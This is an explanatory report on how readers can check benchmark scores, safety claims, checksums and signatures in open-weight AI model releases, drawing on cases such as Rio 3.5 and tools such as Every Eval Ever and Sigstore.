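# Checking benchmark and safety claims in open-weight model releases

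## What a release note claims and what can be checked

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download and run, whether or not the training data and code are public. Developers publish these models with information about their performance and safety, such as benchmark scores, counts of passed safety tests and sometimes cryptographic material like checksums, signatures and certificates. In this report, a release note is any text that presents this information, whether it appears on the model's web page, in a technical report or in an announcement. The numbers in a release note are usually self-reported results, meaning that the developer ran the test, scored it and published the result.

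A reader can check more of a release note's claims about an open-weight model than about a closed model such as ChatGPT, whose workings outsiders cannot inspect. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) sets a fairly strict standard for the term "open-weight". The developer must provide the complete weights and tokenizer, a full description of the architecture, and enough code to run the model on any input and read the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. A downloaded copy also stays the same while a reader tests it, whereas OpenAI can change ChatGPT at any time.

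### What is in a release

Developers usually put the files on a model hub, a website that hosts models for download. Hugging Face runs the best-known one, where each model has its own folder, or repository. The weights take up nearly all the space. When IplanRio, the municipal IT company of Rio de Janeiro, released a model named Rio 3.5 Open 397B in June 2026, the repository held 97 weight files totaling about 807 GB, according to Exame's *Prefeitura do Rio lança IA própria e supera modelos abertos* (2026). The repository also holds configuration files, which specify settings such as the number of layers in the network and the maximum length of text it accepts. Tokenizer files hold the rules for splitting text into the units that the model processes. Many releases also include a chat template, which puts a user's message in the same format as the training conversations. Editing any of these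 smaller files can change the model's answers even if the weights stay the same.

The model card is the first page a visitor sees, and is stored as a text file named README.md. Hugging Face's *Model(s) Release Checklist* advises publishers to include the licence, training datasets, base model (if the new model derives from another), technical specifications, benchmark results, and known limitations and biases. The company's *Evaluate on the Hub* describes a card as an overview of a model's capabilities "from the author's perspective". Practice varies a good deal. Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues analysed 7,902 Hugging Face projects and found that those documenting evaluations also tended to document risks, but that high performers on the platform's largest competitive leaderboard were less accountable.

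Most language model cards have a table of benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. SWE-bench Verified, for instance, has 500 programming problems. Human annotators checked each one to make sure the description was clear, the tests were correct and the problem was solvable. The score is a pass rate, which is the percentage of tasks the model solves.

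An evaluation harness is the software that feeds test items to the model, collects the answers and scores them. If the model has to take actions such as editing files or running commands, the harness also supplies the tools. More than two dozen harnesses exist, according to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, and scores on nominally the same evaluation can differ by as much as 20 percentage points. Hugging Face researchers noticed conflicting scores for the same LLaMA model on MMLU, a widely used benchmark, and after a lengthy investigation attributed the conflict to different harnesses. A score reported without its harness is therefore incomplete, and a table of such scores from several developers may not be a valid comparison.

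### An invented release note

The note below is invented. There is no Example-7B and no developer behind it, though real releases carry every kind of evidence in it.

> **Example-7B**, an open-weight language model with 7 billion parameters
>
> Safety: 2,000 tests, 0 failures
>
> Coding: 81% on a 500-task benchmark
>
> Integrity: SHA-256 checksums for all files
>
> Certificate: attestation certificate, signed by the developer
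>
> Security ledger: 340 entries, hash-chained

The safety line gives the number of tests and how many the model failed, but not what the model was asked to do, who wrote the tests, or what would have counted as a failure. The coding line works out to 405 tasks solved and 95 unsolved, and omits the harness, the settings, and the number of attempts per task.

After its claims about behaviour, the note gives checksums for the files. A checksum (or digest) is a short, fixed-length value computed from a file, and it changes if any bit of the file changes. SHA-256 is a standard method for computing one. Readers can recompute the checksum after downloading a file and compare the two values without the developer's help. An attestation is a signed statement about a file or a computation, and its authority comes from whoever signed it. The developer signed this one, so the certificate adds only a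 digital signature (a value showing that the holder of a particular private key approved particular bytes) to the developer's word. The ledger is an ordered record of events in which each entry includes the digest of the previous one. The developer says the ledger has 340 entries but not what they record.

All this looks like five separate pieces of evidence, and a hurried reader may well add them up. But they all come from the same party, and they bear on different questions:

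- Are these the developer's files?
- Who made the statement?
- Did the developer run the test as described?
- Does the test measure what its name suggests?
- Does the result hold for the copy the reader runs?

### Why the questions come apart

Model files need checking because an impostor may have uploaded them. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern et al., 2025) collects cases of attackers uploading models under names that resemble a reputable organisation's. It also cites researchers who found 1,681 leaked Hugging Face access tokens, which could let an outsider upload a malicious model under somebody else's account. A matching checksum shows that the download is identical to the file from which the checksum was computed, but not who computed it. Hugging Face lets publishers sign their uploads, but fewer than 2% of the models on the hub are signed.

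EvalEval's "verified" tick shows who reported a test result, but readers can easily take it as a sign that the result is accurate. EvalEval runs a catalogue of test results named Evaluation Cards, and its *Get a verified checkmark* offers the tick for results that arrive through the developer's own Hugging Face account. In Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results*, "verified" means that the evaluation ran on Hugging Face's own computing service with a particular open harness, Inspect AI. A reader who sees "verified" next to a score therefore has to find out whose tick it is. The absence of bad scores from a model's page is also weak evidence that there are none. Anyone can propose a result for any model's page on the Hugging Face hub, but, as EvalEval points out, the model's author can close the proposal or hide the result.

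SZL Holdings publishes models with file hashes, signed receipts and a ledger much like Example-7B's. It writes that the signed receipts "do not establish independent quality, safety, or authorship."

A benchmark score also depends on how the developer ran the test. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) gives an example from a closed model, GPT-6 Astra, which scored 63% on one benchmark with that benchmark's standard harness and higher with a more powerful one. OpenAI's announcement did say that its scores are the maximum at any level of effort. Many developers disclose less, and nobody can check how they ran a test if they hardly describe it. In the results that IBM Research and its partners have gathered, model providers gave the temperature, a setting for how random the model's output is, less than 25% of the time, and identified the platform that served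 the model 2% of the time.

A test can also run exactly as described and measure the wrong thing. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from real bugs that programmers have since fixed, so the solution to each exists in the project's later history. The review site AiCybr reports in *IQuest-Coder-V1* that the developer IQuestLab corrected its score on this benchmark from 81.4% to 76.2%, because its outdated test environment had given the model access to future versions of the code, and the first score partly measured the model's ability to look up solutions. To prevent this, the outside evaluator Epoch AI says in *SWE-bench Verified* that it removes all history after the date of each problem and cuts off network access.

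A published score may come from a different system than the one the reader runs. Alibaba's Qwen team publishes the weights of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B but also sells a hosted version, Qwen3.5-Plus, with built-in tools and a longer default context. For Rio 3.5, Exame reported three results from a project member on a mathematics benchmark: 80.9 for the base model, 84.5 after further training, and 89.5 with a special reasoning layer switched on. Common programs for running models, such as llama.cpp, reportedly lack that layer, so their users would get a score about five points lower. Many people also run a quantised copy, which stores the weights at lower precision to save memory. One such copy, *Rio 3.5 Open 397B GGUF*, was not the source of any score on the original card. It also has a different chat template, because its maker thought the original was misleading about how the model was made.

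### A correct checksum on a wrong number

Suppose the developer of Example-7B never ran the coding benchmark and made up the score of 81%. Every checksum would still match, and the signature on the certificate would still be valid because the developer did sign it. The ledger could hold an entry reading "coding evaluation complete, 81%", with the chain of digests intact. A reader could confirm all of this and still not know how well the model writes code.

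Nobody has shown that IplanRio invented a score, but its claims about Rio 3.5 were also disputed. The original card described the model as developed by IplanRio and post-trained (trained further) from Alibaba's Qwen 3.5. On 14 June 2026, the day of Exame's article, the Chinese laboratory Nex-AGI challenged this in a post by 00INDEX, *Rio-3.5-Open-397B ≈ 0.6 x Nex-N2_pro + 0.4 x Qwen*. Nex-AGI alleged that the published weights were a weighted average of its own model and Qwen's, with no sign of training by IplanRio.

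The argument for it is simple arithmetic, which the programming blog AkitaOnRails sets out in *The Rio 3.5 LLM Controversy. Plagiarism?* (2026). If Rio = α·Nex + (1 − α)·Qwen, then for every block of weights

Rio − Qwen = α·(Nex − Qwen).

The test is to subtract Qwen's weights from those of both models, then check whether the two differences point in the same direction and whether α is about the same from block to block. For the parts it listed, Nex-AGI reported α values between roughly 0.57 and 0.59 and a directional match of 0.98 to 0.99, where 1 is perfect. Two models trained separately from the same base would be similar, but there is no reason for their differences from it to line up this closely. Nex-AGI is an interested party, and the blogger did not repeat the calculation. However, IplanRio soon admitted to the Brazilian technology site TecMundo that it had merged the two models,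 and said it had published test files by mistake instead of the final version (Gonçalves, 2026, *Prefeitura do Rio é acusada de cópia ao lançar modelo de IA*). The corrected card, Prefeitura do Rio's *Rio-3.5-Open-397B*, contains an apology and the explanation that the final model had been trained further by learning from a stronger model.

If that explanation is true, everyone who downloaded the original release got the wrong model, even though the files were genuine, came from IplanRio's own account, and would have matched any checksum computed from them. If the scores on the card came from the final version, they described files that nobody outside the project could get. Something similar happened in 2024, when outside testers got poor results from Reflection 70B, a heavily promoted model. According to The Decoder's *World's best open source model falls short of promised performance*,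 its creator, Matt Shumer, also blamed problems with the upload, but the replacement weights did worse too than the version he had let selected people try through a private connection.

### Taking a model card at face value

Meiklejohn and colleagues argue that readers must take the information on a model card at face value, because it comes with no proof and nothing prevents the publisher from lying. Even an honest publisher may not want to reveal the training data. Meiklejohn and colleagues compare the training data to the components that a program builds on, and the training run to the process that turns source code into a finished product. Somebody can interfere at each stage. They propose that publishers sign their models, but acknowledge that users can't learn from a signature alone what a model does or how it was made.

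The argument seems right for statements about the past, because no amount of work on the Example-7B weights will reveal whether the developer ran 2,000 safety tests in the spring, or ran 2,300 and left out those with bad results. It is weaker for benchmark scores, because the reader has the weights and can run the test again. Michaelov and colleagues conclude that open weights are enough to evaluate a model, so a publisher who lies about a score risks getting caught. The size of that risk depends on who has the resources to check. The blogger who wrote up the Rio affair did not test the model, because it was too large for a machine with 128 GB of memory.

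People who don't want to rely on a publisher's own claims disagree about what to use instead. One group wants published results that anyone can rerun. Hugging Face's *Community Evals* (2026) states this group's complaint in its subtitle, "we're done trusting black-box leaderboards over the community". According to InfoQ (2026), the proposed solution is to link each model to its benchmarks through reproducible specifications and a visible history of who submitted which score.

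Others rely on cryptographic records, which a reader can check without trusting the website that hosts the files. NVIDIA, for example, signs every model it hosts in its own catalogue.

Advocates of independent evaluators care most about who runs the tests. They want someone the developer does not control, who decides what to test and what to publish. *Safety cases we can check together*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes one form of this, in which a laboratory states its safety claims before a release and invites third parties to audit the model against them.

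## The case for published results that anyone can rerun

Supporters of rerunnable results are happy for developers to test their own models. The developer has the model first and knows things that an outsider has to look up or guess, such as the chat format in the training data, the temperature that suits the model, and how many tokens it needs to reason before it answers. An outside tester who gets one of these wrong may report a score that is too low. Waiting for outsiders would also leave many new models with no scores on release day.

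Developers have an interest in high scores, but publishing the weights makes it risky to exaggerate. If a developer claims that Example-7B solves 81% of the coding tasks when it really solves 60%, anyone with a suitable machine can find out, and the developer knows this before writing the release note. Not every reader has to rerun the test, as long as somebody might. Independent evaluators also make mistakes, and the same check applies to them. *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (2026) tests only open-weight models so that other researchers can repeat its results.

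All this assumes that a rerun repeats the original test, but two people can run the same benchmark on the same weights in quite different ways.

### Rerunning a score step by step

A reader who wants to check the 81% has to settle eight things before starting, and needs information from the developer for each.

1. Pin the model revision. A Hugging Face repository keeps its history, and every saved version (a commit) has a 40-character identifier. The developer should publish the identifier of the version that produced the score, since the files under a model's name can change, as they did for Rio 3.5. *Finding Icebergs in Language-Model Workflow* (2026) lists these identifiers for the open-weight models in its experiments. Some hosted services did not reveal which version they were running, and the paper reports those results separately because nobody can reproduce them exactly.

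2. Pin the benchmark version. Maintainers correct faulty tasks and drop others, so the same percentage on two versions may mean different things. The developer should name the version and, if it ran only some of the tasks, list them.

3. Copy the prompt, including the instructions, any worked examples and the chat template around them. The safest thing for the developer to publish is the complete text that the model received for each task, because people can fill in a template differently.

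4. Set the temperature. At 0 the model always picks the most likely next token (a word or piece of a word), and at higher values it chooses more randomly. The developer should publish the temperature and any other sampling rule. *ProactBench* (2026), for example, gives a temperature of 0.7 for the models it ran locally, and limits their choice to the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. Its overall scores varied by less than 1.6 percentage points across three runs, so a reader has some idea of how much difference to put down to chance.

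5. Set the token limit, which is the maximum length of an answer. A model that hits the limit while still reasoning usually fails the task, even if it was on the right track. *ProactBench* allows its reasoning models 32,000 tokens, and a rerun with 4,000 would be a harder test.

6. Supply the same tools. For a coding benchmark the developer should publish the harness and its version, the commands the model could use, the time limits, and whether it had internet access. The effect can be enormous. In records that Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) present in *Every Eval Ever*, the closed model Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.8% on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing published research, when it worked through the Claude Code program, and 42.2% through a program named CORE-Agent. The older Claude Opus 4.1 did better with CORE-Agent (51.1% against 42.2%), so a reader can't simply subtract a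 fixed amount for the better tools.

7. Match the number of attempts. The developer should say how many tries the model had at each task and how it combined them. Counting a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds gives a higher score than counting only the first.

8. Use the same scoring code, which the developer should publish too. Batzner and colleagues give an example with perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. Llama-2-7B had a perplexity of 5.47 by one program and 8.79 by another, although the total prediction error was identical. One program had averaged the error over tokens and the other over words.

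The reader can then run the 500 tasks and compare the results one by one. Comparing only the totals is risky. If two runs each solve 405 tasks but fail on entirely different ones, both score 81% even though their results differ on 190 tasks. Comparing individual results requires the developer to publish the outcome of every task, preferably with the model's full answers, as IQuestLab did for its coding model.

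Readers can also run the scoring code on published answers, which takes less compute than running the model again. *SlopBench* (2026), a benchmark of repetitive AI writing, has released its models' outputs and its scoring program, and running the program on the outputs reproduces the mechanical scores exactly. However, nobody can regenerate the outputs exactly, because the release lacks a full record of the run and its software versions. Rescoring catches arithmetic mistakes and lenient scoring, but someone has to run the weights to catch a developer who had a stronger model write the answers.

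### Result files and the two "verified" marks

Hugging Face's standard place for a model's benchmark scores is a folder named `.eval_results` in the model's repository. Each score is in a small text file and appears on both the model's page and the benchmark's leaderboard. The benchmark has its own repository with a file, written in the Inspect AI harness's format, that describes how to run the benchmark, so in principle everyone who reports a score on it can run the same test.

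Hugging Face requires a result file to include only the benchmark, the task and the score. The benchmark's revision, the date, a link to the source and notes on the setup are optional, and the format has no separate fields for the temperature, the token limit or the model revision. Example-7B's developer could post the 81% in a valid file that lacks the information a reader needs for nearly every step above.

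Scores on the hub can carry four badges. "Community" marks a proposed result that the model's owner has not yet merged into the repository. "Leaderboard" links to the benchmark, and "source" links to the logs or another page where the result came from. "Verified" marks a run on Hugging Face Jobs, the company's computing service, and requires a valid cryptographic token.

The "verified" checkmark on Evaluation Cards confirms only who sent the result. If Example-7B's developer invented the 81% and sent it to EvalEval through its own Hugging Face account, Evaluation Cards would mark the score as verified because it came from the organisation named beside it. The score could not earn Hugging Face's verified badge, because no run took place. If a student then ran the benchmark in Hugging Face Jobs and got 64%, that score could earn Hugging Face's badge, but it would have no checkmark on Evaluation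 Cards unless an organisation submitted it.

Even people who work on these systems can mistake evidence that an evaluation ran for independent verification. The EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* describes Hugging Face's badge as meaning "independently verified", but nothing in Hugging Face's own description requires someone other than the developer to start the job. The badge is good evidence that a run happened, but weaker evidence that anyone independent chose how to do it.

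### A fuller record

Every Eval Ever, which the EvalEval Coalition launched in February 2026, is a format for test results and a public database of them. The database covers over 22,000 models and about 2,300 benchmarks. Each record lists the model, the service or program that ran it, and who ran the test, including whether they were the developer or an outside party. It has fields for the generation settings, such as the temperature and the sequences that end an answer. It also includes how to interpret the score, such as whether higher or lower is better. An optional second file holds the prompt, answer and score for every item.

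Contributors can omit a setting they don't know, and the database marks it as absent rather than filling in a default. The database also keeps conflicting results. For example, LLaMA 65B's two MMLU scores, 63.7 and 48.8, are both valid records, each listed with its harness. To correct a record that the database has accepted, contributors must add a new one and leave the original unchanged.

Batzner and colleagues used the format to measure how often a careful rerun agrees with an official result. They took published records from HELM, a large evaluation project that started at Stanford, and ran the same tests on their own machines. They tested three open-weight models (Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B) on 14 benchmarks, for a total of 42 comparisons. To ensure they compared the same questions, they computed a SHA-256 digest of each prompt together with its first correct answer and paired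 items whose digests matched. They then counted how often the official and local scores for an item were equal.

The pairing worked in 39 of the 42 comparisons. The other three all involved Entity-Matching, a benchmark for judging whether two product listings describe the same item. Both sides had 1,000 examples, numbered in the same way and drawn from the same data with the same random seed, but they shared no questions. Pandas, a standard data-processing library, had changed the order of its rows between versions, so the same seed selected different examples. Anyone matching examples by number would have compared answers to different questions without noticing.

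Pythia's official score on a reasoning benchmark was wrong for another reason. HELM, which had apparently run the model through the hosting company Together.ai, recorded empty answers and a score of zero. Batzner and colleagues ran it locally with Hugging Face's own software and got real answers and a low score above zero. The test's settings ended an answer at the first line break, and each of Pythia's answers in the official run began with one, so the harness discarded everything after it.

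On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, the two sides agreed on 92% to 93% of scores for all three models. Here the temperature was 1.0, so some disagreement was inevitable. If a model has probability p of getting an item right in any one run, two independent runs agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has the probability

p² + (1 − p)².

If a model gets an item right 90% of the time, two independent runs will both be right or both be wrong on it 82% of the time (0.81 + 0.01). Agreement over a whole benchmark is higher than the average accuracy would suggest, because the runs nearly always agree on very easy and very hard items. The WikiFact runs also differed in the number of answers kept per question, with one in the official records and five in the local ones.

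Some disagreements remained, mostly in Pythia's answers. Batzner and colleagues suspect the software that ran the model, but could not separate its effect from other possible causes, such as numerical precision or tokenizer differences.

None of the causes they identified involved dishonesty, but Pythia still had an official score of zero that it did not deserve. This example supports the case for reruns because HELM did not develop Pythia and had no reason to understate its score, yet it took a second run to expose the mistake. A mismatch alone proves little, however. If a reader reran Example-7B's coding test and got 74%, the developer might have lied, or the reader might have had a different version of pandas. Batzner and colleagues could tell such causes apart only because HELM had published its prompts, settings and individual answers.

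### How much is missing

Most published results come without the information needed to rerun them. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, using data from Every Eval Ever up to June 2026. They checked whether each combination of model, benchmark and metric came with the most basic settings needed for a rerun. For ordinary tests, these were only the temperature and the token limit. Tests of the model as an agent, in which it takes actions over many steps, also required the harness and the evaluation's plan and limits.

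This is a minimal requirement, and 96.5% of the combinations failed to meet it. The token limit was missing from 95.6% of them and the temperature from 93.9%. The plan and the limits were missing from every agentic test. Developers know best how to run their models, but they reported less than third parties about how they had run them. The database had results from both for 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark, and on average the developers' entries filled 0.0% of the basic fields, against 16.6% for the third parties.

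An empty field shows only that the database lacks the setting. A developer may have given the temperature in a technical report, and whoever copied the score may have left it out. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that the database is incomplete, but they think any platform drawing on the same sources would find the same gaps. They are probably right about the overall picture, though I would put less weight on the exact figure of zero.

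Their figures also weaken the claim that the threat of a rerun keeps developers honest. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, so readers can rarely compare two reports of the same test. That party was often a third party rather than the developer. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, 383 of the 401 models had results only from third parties. Developers were the sole source most often for agentic benchmarks (15.1%) and hardly ever for safety benchmarks (0.8%). Some people surely rerun a test, get the expected score and never publish it, but readers can't count them.

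Cost must be part of the reason. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating just the runs in their database would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, not counting the most expensive kinds of test.

When several organisations reported a result, their scores often differed. Reuel and colleagues found 181 cases in which more than one organisation had reported the same metric for the same model and benchmark. In 94 of these (51.9%), the scores differed by more than 5% of the metric's range, or five points on a scale from 0 to 100. For GPT-5, a closed model, three organisations reported scores from 84.7% to 98.9% on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500.

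Not all of these are real disagreements about one model on one test. The software that matches different names for the same benchmark was right 77.4% of the time in a manual check, so some groups may mix two benchmarks. One striking gap, 20.9% against 61.8% on MMLU-Pro, is for "Llama 3.2", a name that covers several models of very different sizes. The threshold also doesn't account for chance variation. Still, a reader who sees a single score for a model has good reason to wonder whether a second tester would get the same result.

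### The other columns in the table

A release note usually compares the new model's scores with those of other models. The comparison may be invalid if the developer copied the other models' scores from reports that used a different evaluation harness.

In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) examined a random sample of 40 technical reports on open-weight models, drawn from 64 linked in the documentation of a widely used Hugging Face software library as of November 2026. Only 8 of the 40 had rerun the comparison models under one setup, and another 22 had taken some or all of the comparison scores from other reports. Eight of the 40 included a third-party evaluation.

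Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, coded each report separately and had to support every judgement with a quotation. A script checked that each quotation appeared in the report, and a third model, Grok 4.7, settled disagreements. No human has yet checked the results. The two coders agreed fairly well on these three questions, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.73 and 0.77 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). However, both could have made the same mistake, and the script could not check whether a coder had interpreted the quoted passage correctly.

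The sample goes back to 2020, and the counts are low even among recent reports. Of the 26 reports from 2024 or later, 6 included reruns of their comparison models and 4 had a third-party evaluation. The rates for open-weight models as a whole may well be lower, because the study left out the 80 models in the library whose documentation didn't link to a paper.

### Can shared formats fix this?

Defenders of self-reporting can accept all of these numbers and still argue that the fault lies in how developers report their tests, and that this is much easier to fix than a fault in the tests themselves. The developer already knows the temperature and the token limit, so publishing them takes almost no effort.

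Better tools can remove much of the remaining work. Every Eval Ever has programs that convert the logs of three major harnesses into its format, so a developer doesn't have to type the settings in by hand. Another program, which so far handles only four benchmarks, posts the scores to Hugging Face with a link back to the full record. Before posting, it flags any conflicts with scores already on the model's page.

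Some developers already report their evaluations carefully. Mistral 7B reports scores for every comparison model that its developers reran with their own evaluation software. OLMoE also reports evaluations that its developers ran themselves, and it gives the training data mixture, the amount of training text and the computing power used. Türkoğlu proposes that developers who copy scores should at least say which ones they copied, which would take little effort.

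I find this reply convincing for careless developers, but much less so for those who would prefer not to be checked. Batzner and colleagues chose to accept incomplete records because a stricter rule would have excluded most existing results, and Hugging Face asks for even less. A developer can therefore use both systems and still withhold the settings. A dishonest developer can then answer any disappointing rerun by saying that the tester used the wrong settings, which makes the original score hard to refute as well as hard to confirm.

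Complete documentation can also mislead, because someone can fully document a poor test. Reuel and colleagues worry that developers will present a high score for complete documentation as if it showed that the evaluation was good.

Shared formats also can't help when the test is private. Example-7B's developer could publish every setting for its 2,000 safety tests, and readers would still need the prompts to rerun them. There can be good reasons to keep prompts private. Some might help people misuse a model, and public ones can end up in the training data of later models, which would then have seen the test in advance.

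## Checksums and signatures

Checking that a downloaded file is the one the developer published is much easier than rerunning a benchmark. It takes about a minute on a laptop and gives a yes-or-no answer, and makers of ordinary software have used the same methods for decades. The first reason to keep cryptographic records is that a score is of little use to a reader whose files differ from the ones the developer tested.

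### SHA-256

SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit digest, which programs usually print as 64 characters using the digits 0 to 9 and the letters a to f. Even a one-bit change to the file produces a very different digest. The words "hello" and "Hello" differ by one bit in ASCII, but their digests begin 2cf24dba and 185f8db3.

There are 2^256 possible digests (about 10^77) and no limit on the number of files, so many files must share each digest. Digests still offer protection because these matching files are so hard to find. An attacker trying one file after another would need about 2^256 attempts to find a second file with the same digest as Example-7B's weights. A billion computers, each trying a trillion files a second, would take roughly 4 × 10^48 years.

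A dishonest developer has an easier task because it can prepare two files together, a harmless one for testers and a harmful one for everyone else. Finding any pair with matching checksums takes about 2^128 attempts, which would still take the same billion computers ten billion years. Nobody has published a shortcut that makes either attack practical. Researchers did find shortcuts for two older functions, MD5 and SHA-1, so an MD5 checksum no longer rules out a prepared pair.

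To check a file, a reader runs `sha256sum` on Linux, `shasum -a 256` on a Mac or `Get-FileHash` in Windows PowerShell, and compares the output with the published value. All 64 characters have to match. Comparing only the first eight checks just 32 bits, which an attacker with an ordinary computer can match in about four billion attempts.

Meiklejohn and colleagues timed the computation of digests on a server with 128 virtual processors. Mistral-7B (a 27 GB repository) took about one second, and Llama 3.1 405B (2,276 GB) took 32 minutes. Disk speed can be the limit, so a laptop that reads half a gigabyte a second would need about a minute for Mistral-7B. To save time, their software can split a large file into pieces, compute a digest for each, and then compute a digest of the list. The result differs from the output of `sha256sum` on the whole file, so the reader has to know which method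 the developer used.

If a few bytes of Example-7B change during download, the digests won't match and the reader can download the file again. But someone with a leaked access token can replace the weights and edit the model card to show the malicious file's checksum, so readers who check the file will get a match. The checksum only helps against this intruder if the reader got it from somewhere else, such as the developer's own website or a copy saved before the attack.

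### Signing a whole release

A release has many files, so the first step towards signing it is a manifest, which lists the path and digest of every file. Example-7B's might look like this, with the invented digests shortened:

```
README.md                          5c1f…a20e
chat_template.jinja                e07b…41d9
config.json                        9a36…f7c2
model-00001-of-00002.safetensors   1d84…06be
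model-00002-of-00002.safetensors   b2f9…8e53
tokenizer.json                     70ca…d915
```

The manifest has its own SHA-256 digest, a single value that depends on every bit of the release. Even for Rio 3.5, which has 97 weight files, this digest would be only 32 bytes long.

The developer then signs the manifest with a private key, which they keep secret, and publishes the matching public key. The signing program combines the private key with the manifest's digest to produce a signature, which anyone can check with the public key. A reader first checks the signature, then recomputes each file's digest and compares it with the one in the manifest. An intruder who swaps the weights must also change the digest listed for them. That change makes the signature invalid, and the intruder can't make a new one without the private key.

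Developers could sign each file separately, but Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that people could then mix signed files that don't belong together. An intruder might combine Example-7B's genuine weights with a genuine but faulty chat template from an earlier release, and every signature would still be valid. A manifest ties the files to each other. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), by the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), says a manifest also lets readers check only the files they need. This is useful when a repository offers the same weights in several formats.

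Red Hat demonstrates the method on a copy of IBM's small Granite 3.2 model. The signed copy passed verification. Deleting `config.json`, a file of a few lines, then caused the program to report a signature mismatch.

The manifest above includes README.md, the model card. If Example-7B's developer signed the manifest, the signature would cover the claim of 81% on the coding benchmark along with the weights. An intruder could not change the number unnoticed, and the developer could not later deny having published it.

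### OpenSSF Model Signing with Sigstore

Everything so far depends on the reader having the right public key. An impostor can make a key pair, sign a malicious model, and publish the public key beside it.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has a standard format for signed models called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways to establish who owns a signing key. A company can use certificates it already has or publish a key without a certificate. The project recommends Sigstore, a free public service that ties signatures to login accounts instead of long-lived keys. Signing with Sigstore takes six steps, nearly all automatic.

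1. The publisher logs in through an identity provider such as Google or GitHub, which issues a token confirming who logged in.
2. The signing program creates a new pair of keys in the computer's memory.
3. The program sends the token and the public key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the key to the publisher's identity, typically for 10 minutes. It also records the certificate in a public log.
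4. The program signs the manifest with the private key.
5. The program sends the signature and the certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's public log of signatures. Rekor returns the time of the entry and a proof that the log contains it.
6. The program discards the private key. The publisher uploads the signature, certificate and proof with the model, usually in a file named `model.sig`.

The certificate expires after 10 minutes, but readers can verify the signature years later. Sigstore's *Security model* explains that the time in the log shows the publisher signed while the certificate was valid. The publisher has no permanent key to guard, and a thief who recovered the temporary key could not use it after the certificate expired.

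To verify the model, the reader has to specify the signer's expected identity and the issuer, the login service that confirmed that identity. For Granite models, IBM's *Signature verification* tells readers to specify Granite.Preview@ibm.com as the identity and IBM's own login service as the issuer. The program checks that the certificate names both, that the signature matches the manifest, that the log entry falls within the certificate's lifetime, and that every file matches its digest. A check that accepted any identity would be nearly worthless, because an impostor with a Google account can get a valid Sigstore signature. The issuer matters too, because a dishonest login service could confirm an address that belongs to someone else.

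Readers still have to learn the right identity from somewhere other than the page they are checking. The Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public source of Python software, suggests a practical fallback in its *Security model and considerations*. Users can trust the first identity they see for a project and treat any later change as a warning. This does not protect them if the first download was malicious, but it would reveal a later takeover of the project.

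### The public log

Rekor's operators should only ever add entries to the log, and its structure lets outsiders check that they do. It is a Merkle tree, in which digests are combined in pairs until only one, the root, remains. For a log of four entries with digests h₁ to h₄,

root = H( H(h₁ ‖ h₂) ‖ H(h₃ ‖ h₄) ),

where H is SHA-256 and ‖ means that one value follows the other. To prove that the log contains the third entry, Rekor supplies h₄ and H(h₁ ‖ h₂). The reader already has h₃, so they can compute the root themselves and compare it with the one that Rekor has signed. This is an inclusion proof.

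Doubling the size of the log adds one digest to the proof. A log of 1,048,576 entries (2^20) needs 20 digests, or 640 bytes, and a log of about a billion entries needs 30. Forging a proof for a missing entry would mean finding a different input with the same digest, which would take a billion computers longer than the age of the universe. The proof comes with the signature, so the reader doesn't have to contact the log. Meiklejohn and colleagues found that, beyond the time needed to compute the digests, signing took about half a second, including the call to Rekor, and verification took about 6 milliseconds.

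A developer can watch the log for signatures under its own name. If a thief or a rogue employee signs a model as the developer, the developer can spot the unexpected public entry and warn people. But someone has to check the log. Sigstore acknowledges that misbehaviour by its own services might go unnoticed if no outsider monitors the logs.

The log makes it easier to discover that a developer has given different models to different users, but doesn't prevent it. Google, which helped to build the signing tool, argues that the log makes this impossible, which is too strong if taken literally. Example-7B's developer could sign two versions and send one only to chosen targets. Both signatures would be valid, but both would also have public entries under the same identity, so the developer would risk discovery. According to Sigstore's *Threat Model*, a hacked log could itself show different contents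 to different users, and monitors would have to compare what they saw to find out.

### Which attacks each check catches

The table assumes that the reader actually runs the check, and that the checksum is on the same page as the file.

| Attack or mistake | Checksum | Signature, checked against the developer's key or identity | The same signature in a public log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted download | Caught | Caught | Caught |
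| Intruder swaps a file | Missed if the intruder also edits the checksum | Caught | Caught |
| Lookalike account | Missed | Caught if the reader asks for the real developer's identity | Caught on the same condition |
| Stolen key or login | Missed | Missed | Missed at first, but the developer can find the entry |
| Malicious publisher | Missed | Missed | Missed, but the entry remains as evidence |
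| False benchmark score | Missed | Missed | Missed |

Lookalike accounts are a current problem. *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1* (The Hacker News, May 2026) described a Hugging Face repository, Open-OSS/privacy-filter, that imitated OpenAI's open-weight model openai/privacy-filter. It copied the model's description word for word and installed a program that stole information from Windows computers. Fadilpašić's *A fake OpenAI repository has taken top spot on Hugging Face* reports that the fake reached 244,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it, but attackers can inflate download counts, so the number of victims may be much lower.

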